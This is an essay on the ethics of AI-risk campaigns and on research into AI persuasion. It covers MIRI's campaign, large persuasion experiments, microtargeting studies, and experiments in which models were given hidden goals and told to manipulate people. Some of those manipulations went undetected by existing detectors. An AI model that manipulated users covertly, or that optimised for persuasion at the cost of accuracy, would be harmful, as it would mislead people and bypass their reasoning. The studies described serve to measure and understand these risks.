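In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president gave the Harvard talk, launched a campaign called Do Not Accept. Its premise is that AI companies are signing the public up to terms that nobody agreed to. MIRI plans to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, the film presents superintelligence as a threat to everything we love but gives no argument for this. It makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without explaining how one would lead to the other.

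Other users of the site defended the film. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better if the feeling comes first and the arguments later, and that popular films such as *The Terminator* have already made the idea familiar. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests few people really care. rcc agreed that emotional appeals were a good direction, but thought most people saw little connection between today's AI and the Terminator.

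rcc was mostly concerned with whether the film would work, but the missing argument is also an ethical problem. Viewers who are given the fear without the argument can't tell whether it is warranted. If they fill the gap with *The Terminator*, they are relying on fiction. The best defence of the film is that a cinema advertisement has little room for argument and can send people to a website that has more.

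MIRI's website *Do not accept* contained a good deal of evidence by early December. It lists terms that the public has supposedly accepted, such as "You accept that we don't understand how they work", and supports them with news reports, company documents and quotations. One item describes the Hugging Face attack, in which around 700 of about 1,200 AI agents took part. Visitors can check these sources, so MIRI is doing what Innocenti says a speaker should do when presenting grounds for fear.

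The evidence is weakest for the term "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". It begins with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% could sign that, so the statement is good evidence that many experts take extinction seriously but poor evidence that they think it very likely.

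But MIRI doesn't seem to be exaggerating its own view. On a page for volunteers, it describes the race to superintelligence as "a path likely to end in human extinction". If the voter leaves the website with an estimate of 80%, his estimate is probably no higher than MIRI's, although it is far higher than the treaty campaigner's. Comparing an audience's estimate with the speaker's only identifies speakers who exaggerate their beliefs. When a sincere speaker holds an unusual view, the audience also needs to know that it is unusual. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%.

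The campaign does better on efficacy. Its website asks visitors to sign a message telling AI companies that the signers don't accept the terms. Signing is easy, but it isn't obvious why the companies would listen. The website also addresses whether a halt could work, citing nuclear treaties, the small number of firms that advanced chipmaking depends on, and ways to verify an agreement. Bigsby and Albarracín found that this kind of information strengthens fear appeals.

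MIRI's page for volunteers asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will happen only if 100,000 others also pledge. This condition is a clever way to address people's fear of wasting their effort, since nobody has to turn up unless the crowd will be large.

### Distress, and who gains from alarm

Fear is unpleasant even when it is fitting. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes how Molly Kinder, a mother of three, was walking home from her children's school when she saw posts in which AI insiders warned of extinction. She had worked as a researcher at Brookings and already knew a lot about how AI might disrupt society, but she told CNN, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

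One case can't show how common such distress is. If the warnings are accurate, the distress may be a reasonable response to bad news. We don't generally think doctors should hide a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings. But a patient has usually gone to the doctor to find out, and can ask what to do next. A parent may come across a warning about extinction on her phone, with nobody to ask and no obvious way to protect her children.

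A campaigner can't decide how much distress is acceptable just by adding up harms and benefits. Suppose a film ruins the evening of a million people and raises the chance of an AI treaty by one in ten thousand. She estimates that the treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the film saves 40,000 lives on average, which would outweigh a million bad evenings even if the film were ten times as upsetting. With stakes this large, the calculation would justify almost any amount of fear, so it is little help in choosing between a disturbing film and a cruel one. The campaigner would do better to ask whether a gentler film could give people the same understanding.

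Critics also complain that alarm helps the companies building AI. They argue that warnings of extinction make the technology seem powerful, which attracts investors. Fear could also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. AI companies sometimes use alarming themes themselves. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a commercial in which Anthropic presents itself as asking "hard questions" about AI. Such an ad could make viewers more worried about AI and more trusting of the company that admitted the danger.

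This complaint has no bearing on whether the danger is real, since people can profit from warnings about real dangers, as locksmiths do from talk of burglary. It also fits some campaigns better than others. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would stop the companies from building what the alarm supposedly advertises. It would also be odd for OpenAI's Chris Lehane to attack "doomer" rhetoric if the company thought it was good for business.

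Still, a company could benefit from vague alarm while opposing specific restrictions. Viewers can look at what a frightening message promotes. If it promotes a treaty or compulsory testing, the companies would bear much of the burden. Viewers have more reason to be suspicious if it promotes only trust in the company that paid for it.

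## How AI systems persuade in conversation

Unlike a film, a chatbot can respond immediately to a person who doubts that an AI treaty would work, and keep responding for as long as the person likes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three very large experiments on how far such conversations change people's opinions. It was published in *Science* in December 2025.

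Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The 707 positions covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Participants then talked by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. People could leave with their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. Then they rated the position again. Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average.

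Some participants read a 200-word message by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation beat the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and by 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues put these gains at 41% and 52% of the message's effect, although 2.9 points would be nearer 48% of the 6.1 they report for GPT-4o's message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for conversation in two American studies. The British experiments were much larger, so they could detect a difference that a smaller study might miss.

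Hackenburg and colleagues asked people who had talked to GPT-4o about their opinions again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

### Size, training and instructions

Building bigger models may make AI less persuasive than some people fear. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training, and found that a tenfold increase went with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Size made no reliable difference among models that leading companies had refined by their own undisclosed methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. By the trend in these experiments, making a model a hundred times larger would add only 3.2 points. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025)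 also reports that extra size helps less and less for single written messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. In the simpler method, they trained two versions of Llama, a model that anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

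The more successful method used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's replies. Using 56,283 conversations for which they knew people's final opinions, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict a person's final opinion from the conversation so far. Each time a participant wrote a message, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment). The participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

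Suppose the voter in the treaty case writes that other countries would cheat. One draft reply explains how inspectors could monitor chip factories, another tells a story about an old arms treaty, and a third changes the subject to jobs. If the reward model predicts that these drafts would leave his support at 48, 51 and 55 respectively, the system sends only the third. It avoids his objection without being told to, because the reward model scores replies only on how persuasive it predicts they will be, regardless of whether they are true or address what he said.

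Choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to the Llama models' original 7.3. It raised the smaller model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems. They may be right, but their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the smaller model still depended on a large company's model to pick its replies. Models from the leading companies gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

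A campaign can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by giving it different instructions, or prompts. The best prompt added 2.3 points to the effect of a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

### Why facts did better than listening

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts. One was simply "Be as persuasive as you can", and most of the others described techniques that political scientists have studied in human persuaders. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before arguing. In moral reframing, the persuader presents a policy as an expression of values the listener already holds, for instance by defending a carbon tax to a conservative as stewardship. Both techniques did worse than the plain instruction. The prompt to supply plenty of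 facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

The likely reason is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. With the fact-giving prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. In a chat of seven exchanges, a model that spends three asking about somebody's experiences has less room for evidence. Moral reframing can also take up space with appeals to values that tell the listener nothing new.

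Another possibility is that AI makes a poor listener, or that people don't believe it cares. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't show that deep canvassing fails when humans do it.

The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the instruction to use facts caused the extra persuasion in these experiments. The effects of conversation and the reward model were also causal. But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims. A prompt that produces more claims probably also produces longer and more confident replies, and any of these could explain the extra persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but the plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The finding about model size has a similar weakness, because large models differ from small ones in other ways, such as their training data.

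A newer study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), also gives some reason for doubt. It found no overall gain from the same fact-giving prompt in two experiments with 19,145 Americans in 2025, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 did much worse with it, raising the share of people on its side by 11 percentage points, compared with 20 under a plain instruction to persuade.

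Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers was not associated with how far people's views moved. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, had the strongest association. This is weak evidence that calls to action persuade, because a chatbot may save them for people who already seem convinced. The ratings also measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims the chatbot made. Still, campaigners can't assume that every model will become more persuasive when told to use facts.

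### More persuasive and less accurate

To find out whether AI persuades people with true information, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the model's (correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81% of the claims above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

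But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the fact-giving prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate, since GPT-3.5 made fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

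Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most effective model, training and prompt. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims. The average conversation across the experiments had 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly one.

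The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More convincingly, when they compared all the conditions and controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that models persuaded more by making more false ones. Training by imitation also raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

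A campaign could therefore probably remove most of the false claims and lose little persuasive effect, as long as it replaced them with true ones. It would have to find the false claims itself, because the audience won't. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People who read false claims were also as likely as those who read true ones to feel they had learned a lot.

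### AI against human persuaders

Studies disagree on whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and humans. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, well within the range of chance. But results varied across the studies more than chance would explain. In one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to succeed.

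Hölbling and colleagues published their meta-analysis in December 2025 but stopped searching for studies in May. Seven of their 12 comparisons used a single AI-written message, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3. Their result is good evidence about old models writing short messages, but it provides little evidence about newer models in conversation.

Chen and colleagues compared newer models with real campaign advertisements. On tuition for immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is less reliable because the video appeared as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took its estimated effect from an earlier study. In both comparisons, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words and the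 video lasted a minute or less, so some of the chatbot's advantage may come from having more time.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set up the fairest contest between human and AI persuaders. Both argued for the same positions on British policy, by text, with people recruited through Prolific. Ordinary people acting as persuaders could earn only a £10 bonus for doing well, but the best performers in every other human group could win up to £1,000. The most accomplished persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone argued about.

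| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

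AI was more persuasive than every group of people it was compared with. The researchers' best estimates also put it ahead of every individual, with the most persuasive human at 9.9 points and the AI models in the same experiments at 13.9. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness also rose, but by so little that it could be chance.

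Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had been writing about 54 words at a time and taking 95 seconds to do so, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants were randomly assigned to the slower version, so speed and length together caused the AI's lead. This is better evidence than the correlation in the earlier experiments, though it doesn't separate the effect of the number of claims from that of the number of words. People who receive 294 words at once may also have less opportunity to think of objections. If that were the main reason for the AI's lead, we might expect the AI's effects to fade faster than the humans', but they didn't.

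In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and were 6 points less persuasive than those with AI. It therefore seems unlikely that listening worked poorly in the earlier experiments only because an AI was doing it.

### Getting people to give money

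In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

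Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve. Such information about efficacy also made fear appeals more effective. Campaigners might benefit from doing the same, since in the petition experiments described earlier, the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

However, a pound is very little to give up, especially when participants have just received it as a bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

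Changes in opinion lasted somewhat better. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the other experiments rated the same positions again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points.

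### When the model has orders to manipulate

All these experiments measured how much people were persuaded, regardless of the tactics used. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to study the tactics as well in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition is close to the trickery account and to Renzo's.

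Participants faced a question about public policy, finance or health. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent anything. A control group read cards with one-sided information. Everyone could then act on their opinion, including by committing money.

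Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics when told to, and that it changed both what people believed and what they did. The results differed between topics and between countries, so experiments on British adults may be a poor guide to how AI persuades people in India. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how successful it was. They point out that their measure of success counts any change of mind, including one caused by a good argument.

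In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, for example to persuade them that investing more is generally a good idea even when the risk is high. Four existing methods for detecting manipulation in a transcript gave scores that did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

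A campaign that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe to use has to check separately whether it uses manipulative tricks and how much it changes people's views. A chatbot can fill its replies with tricks that don't work, and it can also change people's views a great deal without using any trick that a detector would recognise. No one can tell from a transcript whether great skill can make influence manipulative even without tricks.

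### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Superhuman persuasion means persuading more effectively than the best humans can under the same conditions. The term now seems justified for changing policy opinions in one-to-one text conversations. World champions lost clearly to AI even with weeks of notice, a choice of topics and a cash prize on offer, and companies have since released more capable models. The donation experiment supports using the term for soliciting small gifts too, though it compared AI only with one firm's canvassers.

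The AI and the humans didn't compete under the same conditions, because the AI could produce 294 words in under a second and nobody can type that fast. When the AI had to write at human speed, it only matched the best humans, which gives a clue about where its advantage might disappear. The full-speed result is still relevant, because a voter deciding whom to believe won't slow the chatbot down to be fair to a human debater.

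Human persuaders may do better against AI in speech than in text. A debater who takes 95 seconds to write 54 words produces 34 words a minute, including the time she spends reading and thinking. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so she could make far more points aloud. The AI would have to slow down from 294 words a second to a pace listeners can follow. Canvassers also usually talk to people, but in these experiments they had to type. The experiments therefore don't show that AI would beat a good human on the telephone or in person.

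They also don't cover persuasion over months between people who have come to trust each other. No one tested the advantage a campaigner has after working with the same legislator for five years.

### From paid volunteers to a real campaign

The participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In the contest between AI and humans, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign for an AI treaty would have to find people willing to argue with its chatbot for that long without pay, and those people might already be unusually interested in AI.

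The number of people who talk to a chatbot could matter more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign reaches a million people, one in a thousand talks to its chatbot for 15 minutes, and each of them moves by 12 points, the campaign gains 12,000 points in total. An advertisement that moved all million by a twentieth of a point would gain 50,000. The chatbot would still be better if its thousand people were the right ones, such as undecided voters in a close race, or if the campaign could get far more people to talk to it.

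Participants also heard only one persuader on each issue, and nobody warned them about it. In a real campaign over the treaty, a voter might talk to chatbots on both sides, and each side would try to discredit the other's chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this kind of attack on 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken belief that each of them held about economic policy. A single short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%, and a real campaign could repeat such a warning for months.

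People may also hold some opinions more firmly than the ones in these experiments. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points towards her. That is a large effect for such a short conversation, but much smaller than the effect chatbots had on British policy issues, probably in part because people had already heard so much about both candidates.

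Opinions about an AI treaty should be easier to change than opinions about a famous candidate, because few voters know much about AI treaties. In the contest with humans, AI's lead was bigger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). However, AI seems to do best when it has many checkable facts to offer. A chatbot could supply plenty about the Hugging Face incident or the small number of firms that make advanced chips. But the central claim, that AI has perhaps a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, is a forecast, and no fact-checker can rate it as true or false. A voter who hears that forecast alongside 25 facts may think it has been proved.

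## Fitting messages to a person's psychology

In the British experiments, telling a chatbot about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive. This may seem surprising, since good canvassers talk differently to a farmer than to a student, and campaigns pay for personal data. Many people have feared this kind of persuasion since learning that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. Some other experiments have found larger effects. Results vary partly because tailoring takes several steps, and a campaign can fail at any of them.

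### From a trait to a message

To send the voter from the treaty case a message that suits him, a campaign for the AI treaty first has to find out what he is like, by asking him, buying data about him, or inferring his traits from his behaviour. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists Facebook likes, credit card spending and smartphone sensors among the data that algorithms have used to estimate personality. An estimate that is good on average can still be wrong about him. For example, the campaign might assume he has a baby because he buys nappies, when they are for his grandchild.

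Tailoring a message to the wrong traits can make it less persuasive than not tailoring it at all. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages for individual Americans. Untailored messages moved opinion by 6.2 points on average, while messages tailored to traits the reader didn't have moved it by only 3.1.

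The campaign then has to work out how someone with his traits would view the treaty. In one of the experimental debates in *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), an AI model predicted that a participant who was a teacher with a master's degree would value diverse perspectives and worry about censorship. That is plausible, but plenty of teachers want stricter rules for social media. In another debate, a model tried to persuade a supporter of climate reporting rules by pointing out their cost to corporations, which is unlikely to trouble someone who wants the rules.

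Messages tailored to a personality trait are now easy to write. Matz and colleagues asked GPT-3 to write an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and did the same for other traits. But a message that seems to fit a trait may not appeal to people who have it. Agreeable people didn't prefer the advertisements written for them, although a preliminary check suggested the advertisements matched the trait.

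A careful campaign tests its messages before using them. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. That is roughly 800 people per advertisement, which is enough to identify a very good or very bad one but far too few to show which advertisement suits which kind of person. If a campaign divided 800 people into 20 types, it would have 40 of each. Opinions on a 100-point scale usually have a standard deviation of about 25, so a comparison between 40 people who saw the advertisement and 40 who didn't could easily be off by 10 points.

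Finally, a tailored message can reach the wrong person, because families share computers and people forward things to their friends. Campaigns also struggle to learn from their results. The researcher David Rand points out in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that a company selling widgets can see who bought one and adjust its targeting, whereas a political campaign seldom finds out whether an advertisement changed anybody's mind.

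### Sorting the public into segments

Few campaigns know enough to write for one person, so they usually write for groups. The Seismic Foundation, in whose message test jobs ranked first and extinction last, also looked for the groups most likely to act on AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For fifteen of the questions, people placed themselves on a slider between two opposing statements.

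Trippenbach and colleagues first combined questions that people tended to answer in the same way. Otherwise, five questions about civic life would have counted five times as much as one about AI and the economy. They then used the combined answers to place everyone on a kind of map, with similar views close together, and ran a program to find clusters, which could be large, small or stretched out. The program also estimated how likely each person was to belong to each cluster. Because adding clusters always improves the fit, they compared the options using a standard formula that penalises extra ones, and 20 segments scored best.

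They singled out five segments whose members were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more inclined to take civic action. They describe two in detail:

- *Tech-Positive Urbanites*, about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a great deal and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
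- *World Guardians*, about 31 million people, are older, richer and less worried about their own jobs. They worry more about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

A campaign could sensibly talk to the first group about work and to the second about their grandchildren. Segments like these may also be more useful than grouping people by age or party. Tech Policy Press describes a similar exercise in California, which grouped people by what they value, fear and trust because their attitudes to AI didn't divide neatly by party, age or income.

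But the segments are less exact than their names make them sound. Trippenbach and colleagues put each person in their most likely segment, so someone with a 40% chance of being a World Guardian and a 35% chance of belonging to another segment would count as a World Guardian. They also gave Poland the same weight as the United States.

A bigger problem is that the segments show who is worried, but a campaign needs to know who would respond to which message. Worried people may already agree with the campaign, or may respond to the same messages as everyone else. Seismic tested its messages on different people, and Trippenbach and colleagues describe the results for groups such as women, Trump voters and people over 65. Some of these groups differed in ways a campaign could use. For example, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.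 But the best and worst themes were much the same in most groups, so choosing a good theme probably matters more than tailoring the theme to each group.

### Experiments in which tailoring helped

Matz and colleagues report the most favourable results for matching messages to personality. In their first experiment, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone advertisements, one written for people high in a trait and the other for people low in it, and rated which was more effective. Open, conscientious and extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisements written for them. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in a second experiment with 471 people. Later experiments extended the method to exercise and climate policy.

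In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each had a ten-minute written debate with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds of a participant moving further towards the opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Humans who received the same information were no more persuasive than humans who didn't.

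The 81% figure often cited in discussions of personalisation combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of debating an AI. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was also significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

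The best evidence for targeting comes from a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, as reported by MIT News. They showed a range of video advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and recorded which advertisements worked on whom. They then tested different strategies for choosing advertisements on another 5,000 people. Choosing each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the advertisement that worked best overall. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing. The benefit varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

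This was targeting without tailoring, because the researchers chose among finished advertisements and didn't rewrite any.

### Experiments in which it added little

Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailoring by giving GPT-4 up to nine facts about a reader and having it write a message on the spot. These messages moved opinion by 4.8 points on average, compared with 6.2 for the general message. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't favour tailoring. On sanctions against China, the general message did clearly better, moving opinion by 11.9 points compared with 7.3 for the tailored messages. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't help, and no particular fact was more useful than the others.

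They offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may misrepresent what different groups believe. Or it may get the typical opinion of a group such as Democrats right but write as though every member held it, which readers could find stereotyped and off-putting.

Sandra Matz and Jacob Teeny objected that the messages weren't tailored enough, and that demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the first point. Readers of the tailored messages were only slightly more likely to think the message suited someone like them. Hackenburg and Margetts answer the second point by arguing that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political opinions, and that these are the facts campaigns have. They also say they never claimed tailoring can't work.

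Argyle and colleagues likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The strongest evidence that tailoring adds little comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three methods in their British experiments:

1. They put the person's starting opinion, and his written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on conversations labelled with people's opinions and nine other facts, such as age and party.
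3. They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among possible replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

### Donations, invented statistics and heartbeats

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by AI and by human experts in two studies. When both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency to worry), people chose the AI's advertisements 51% of the time, no better than chance. When both used general techniques, such as citing an authority or saying that supplies were short, people chose the AI's advertisements 59% of the time. This suggests that AI's advantage over humans is larger when writing for everyone than when writing for one type of person. But the two studies used different advertisements,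 and neither compared a tailored advertisement with a general one by the same writer.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations in two experiments, in which about 1,300 Americans read short appeals from six cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Tailored appeals did no better than general ones in the first experiment. In the second, people gave 13.7% of the bonus after tailored appeals and 11.1% after general ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Some people received appeals written for their opposite, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might get one meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. People rated AI-written appeals as less persuasive when they were mismatched in this way, but mismatching made no clear difference to their ratings of human-written appeals. This may be because AI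 tailors its appeals more heavily than human writers do.

Timm and colleagues combined personal data with made-up evidence. In a plain debate, GPT-4o-mini moved people 0.78 points on a seven-point scale. Given their demographics and personality scores, it moved them only 0.48 points, apparently because much of each reply was taken up with sympathy and restating their opinions. It did best, at 1.15 points, when one copy of the model suggested an angle for the person, a second invented statistics to fit it, and a third wrote the reply. Only 33 people took part, and each figure could be off by nearly half a point. The best version was also the only one that let the model plan its reply in private, which may have helped as much as the tailored false statistics did.

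In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets argued with a chatbot. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size, signals they couldn't help giving. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this information. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the advantage fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance.

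Disclosure may have caused the drop, but it always came halfway through, when people may also have been getting tired. It is also unclear whether the heart-rate data made the chatbot more persuasive. In the conversations with sensing, the chatbot had extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and these might have made it more persuasive without any data. It also asked fewer questions in those conversations. A comparison with made-up heart rates would show whether the real ones mattered.

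### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared tailored messages with. In their iPhone experiments, Matz and colleagues compared an advertisement that fitted a person with one designed for the opposite type. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares a well-informed AI with an uninformed human. Hackenburg and Margetts used a good general message, which is harder to beat and is what a sensible campaign would otherwise send. In their study, the tailored messages were 1.7 points more persuasive than the mismatched ones but 1.4 points less persuasive than the general one, though neither difference was statistically reliable.

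Even if a chatbot starts with no personal data, a voter soon reveals a lot in conversation. If he writes that he is afraid other countries will cheat, the chatbot can address that fear without data on his age or party. This may be one reason extra information added so little in the British experiments.

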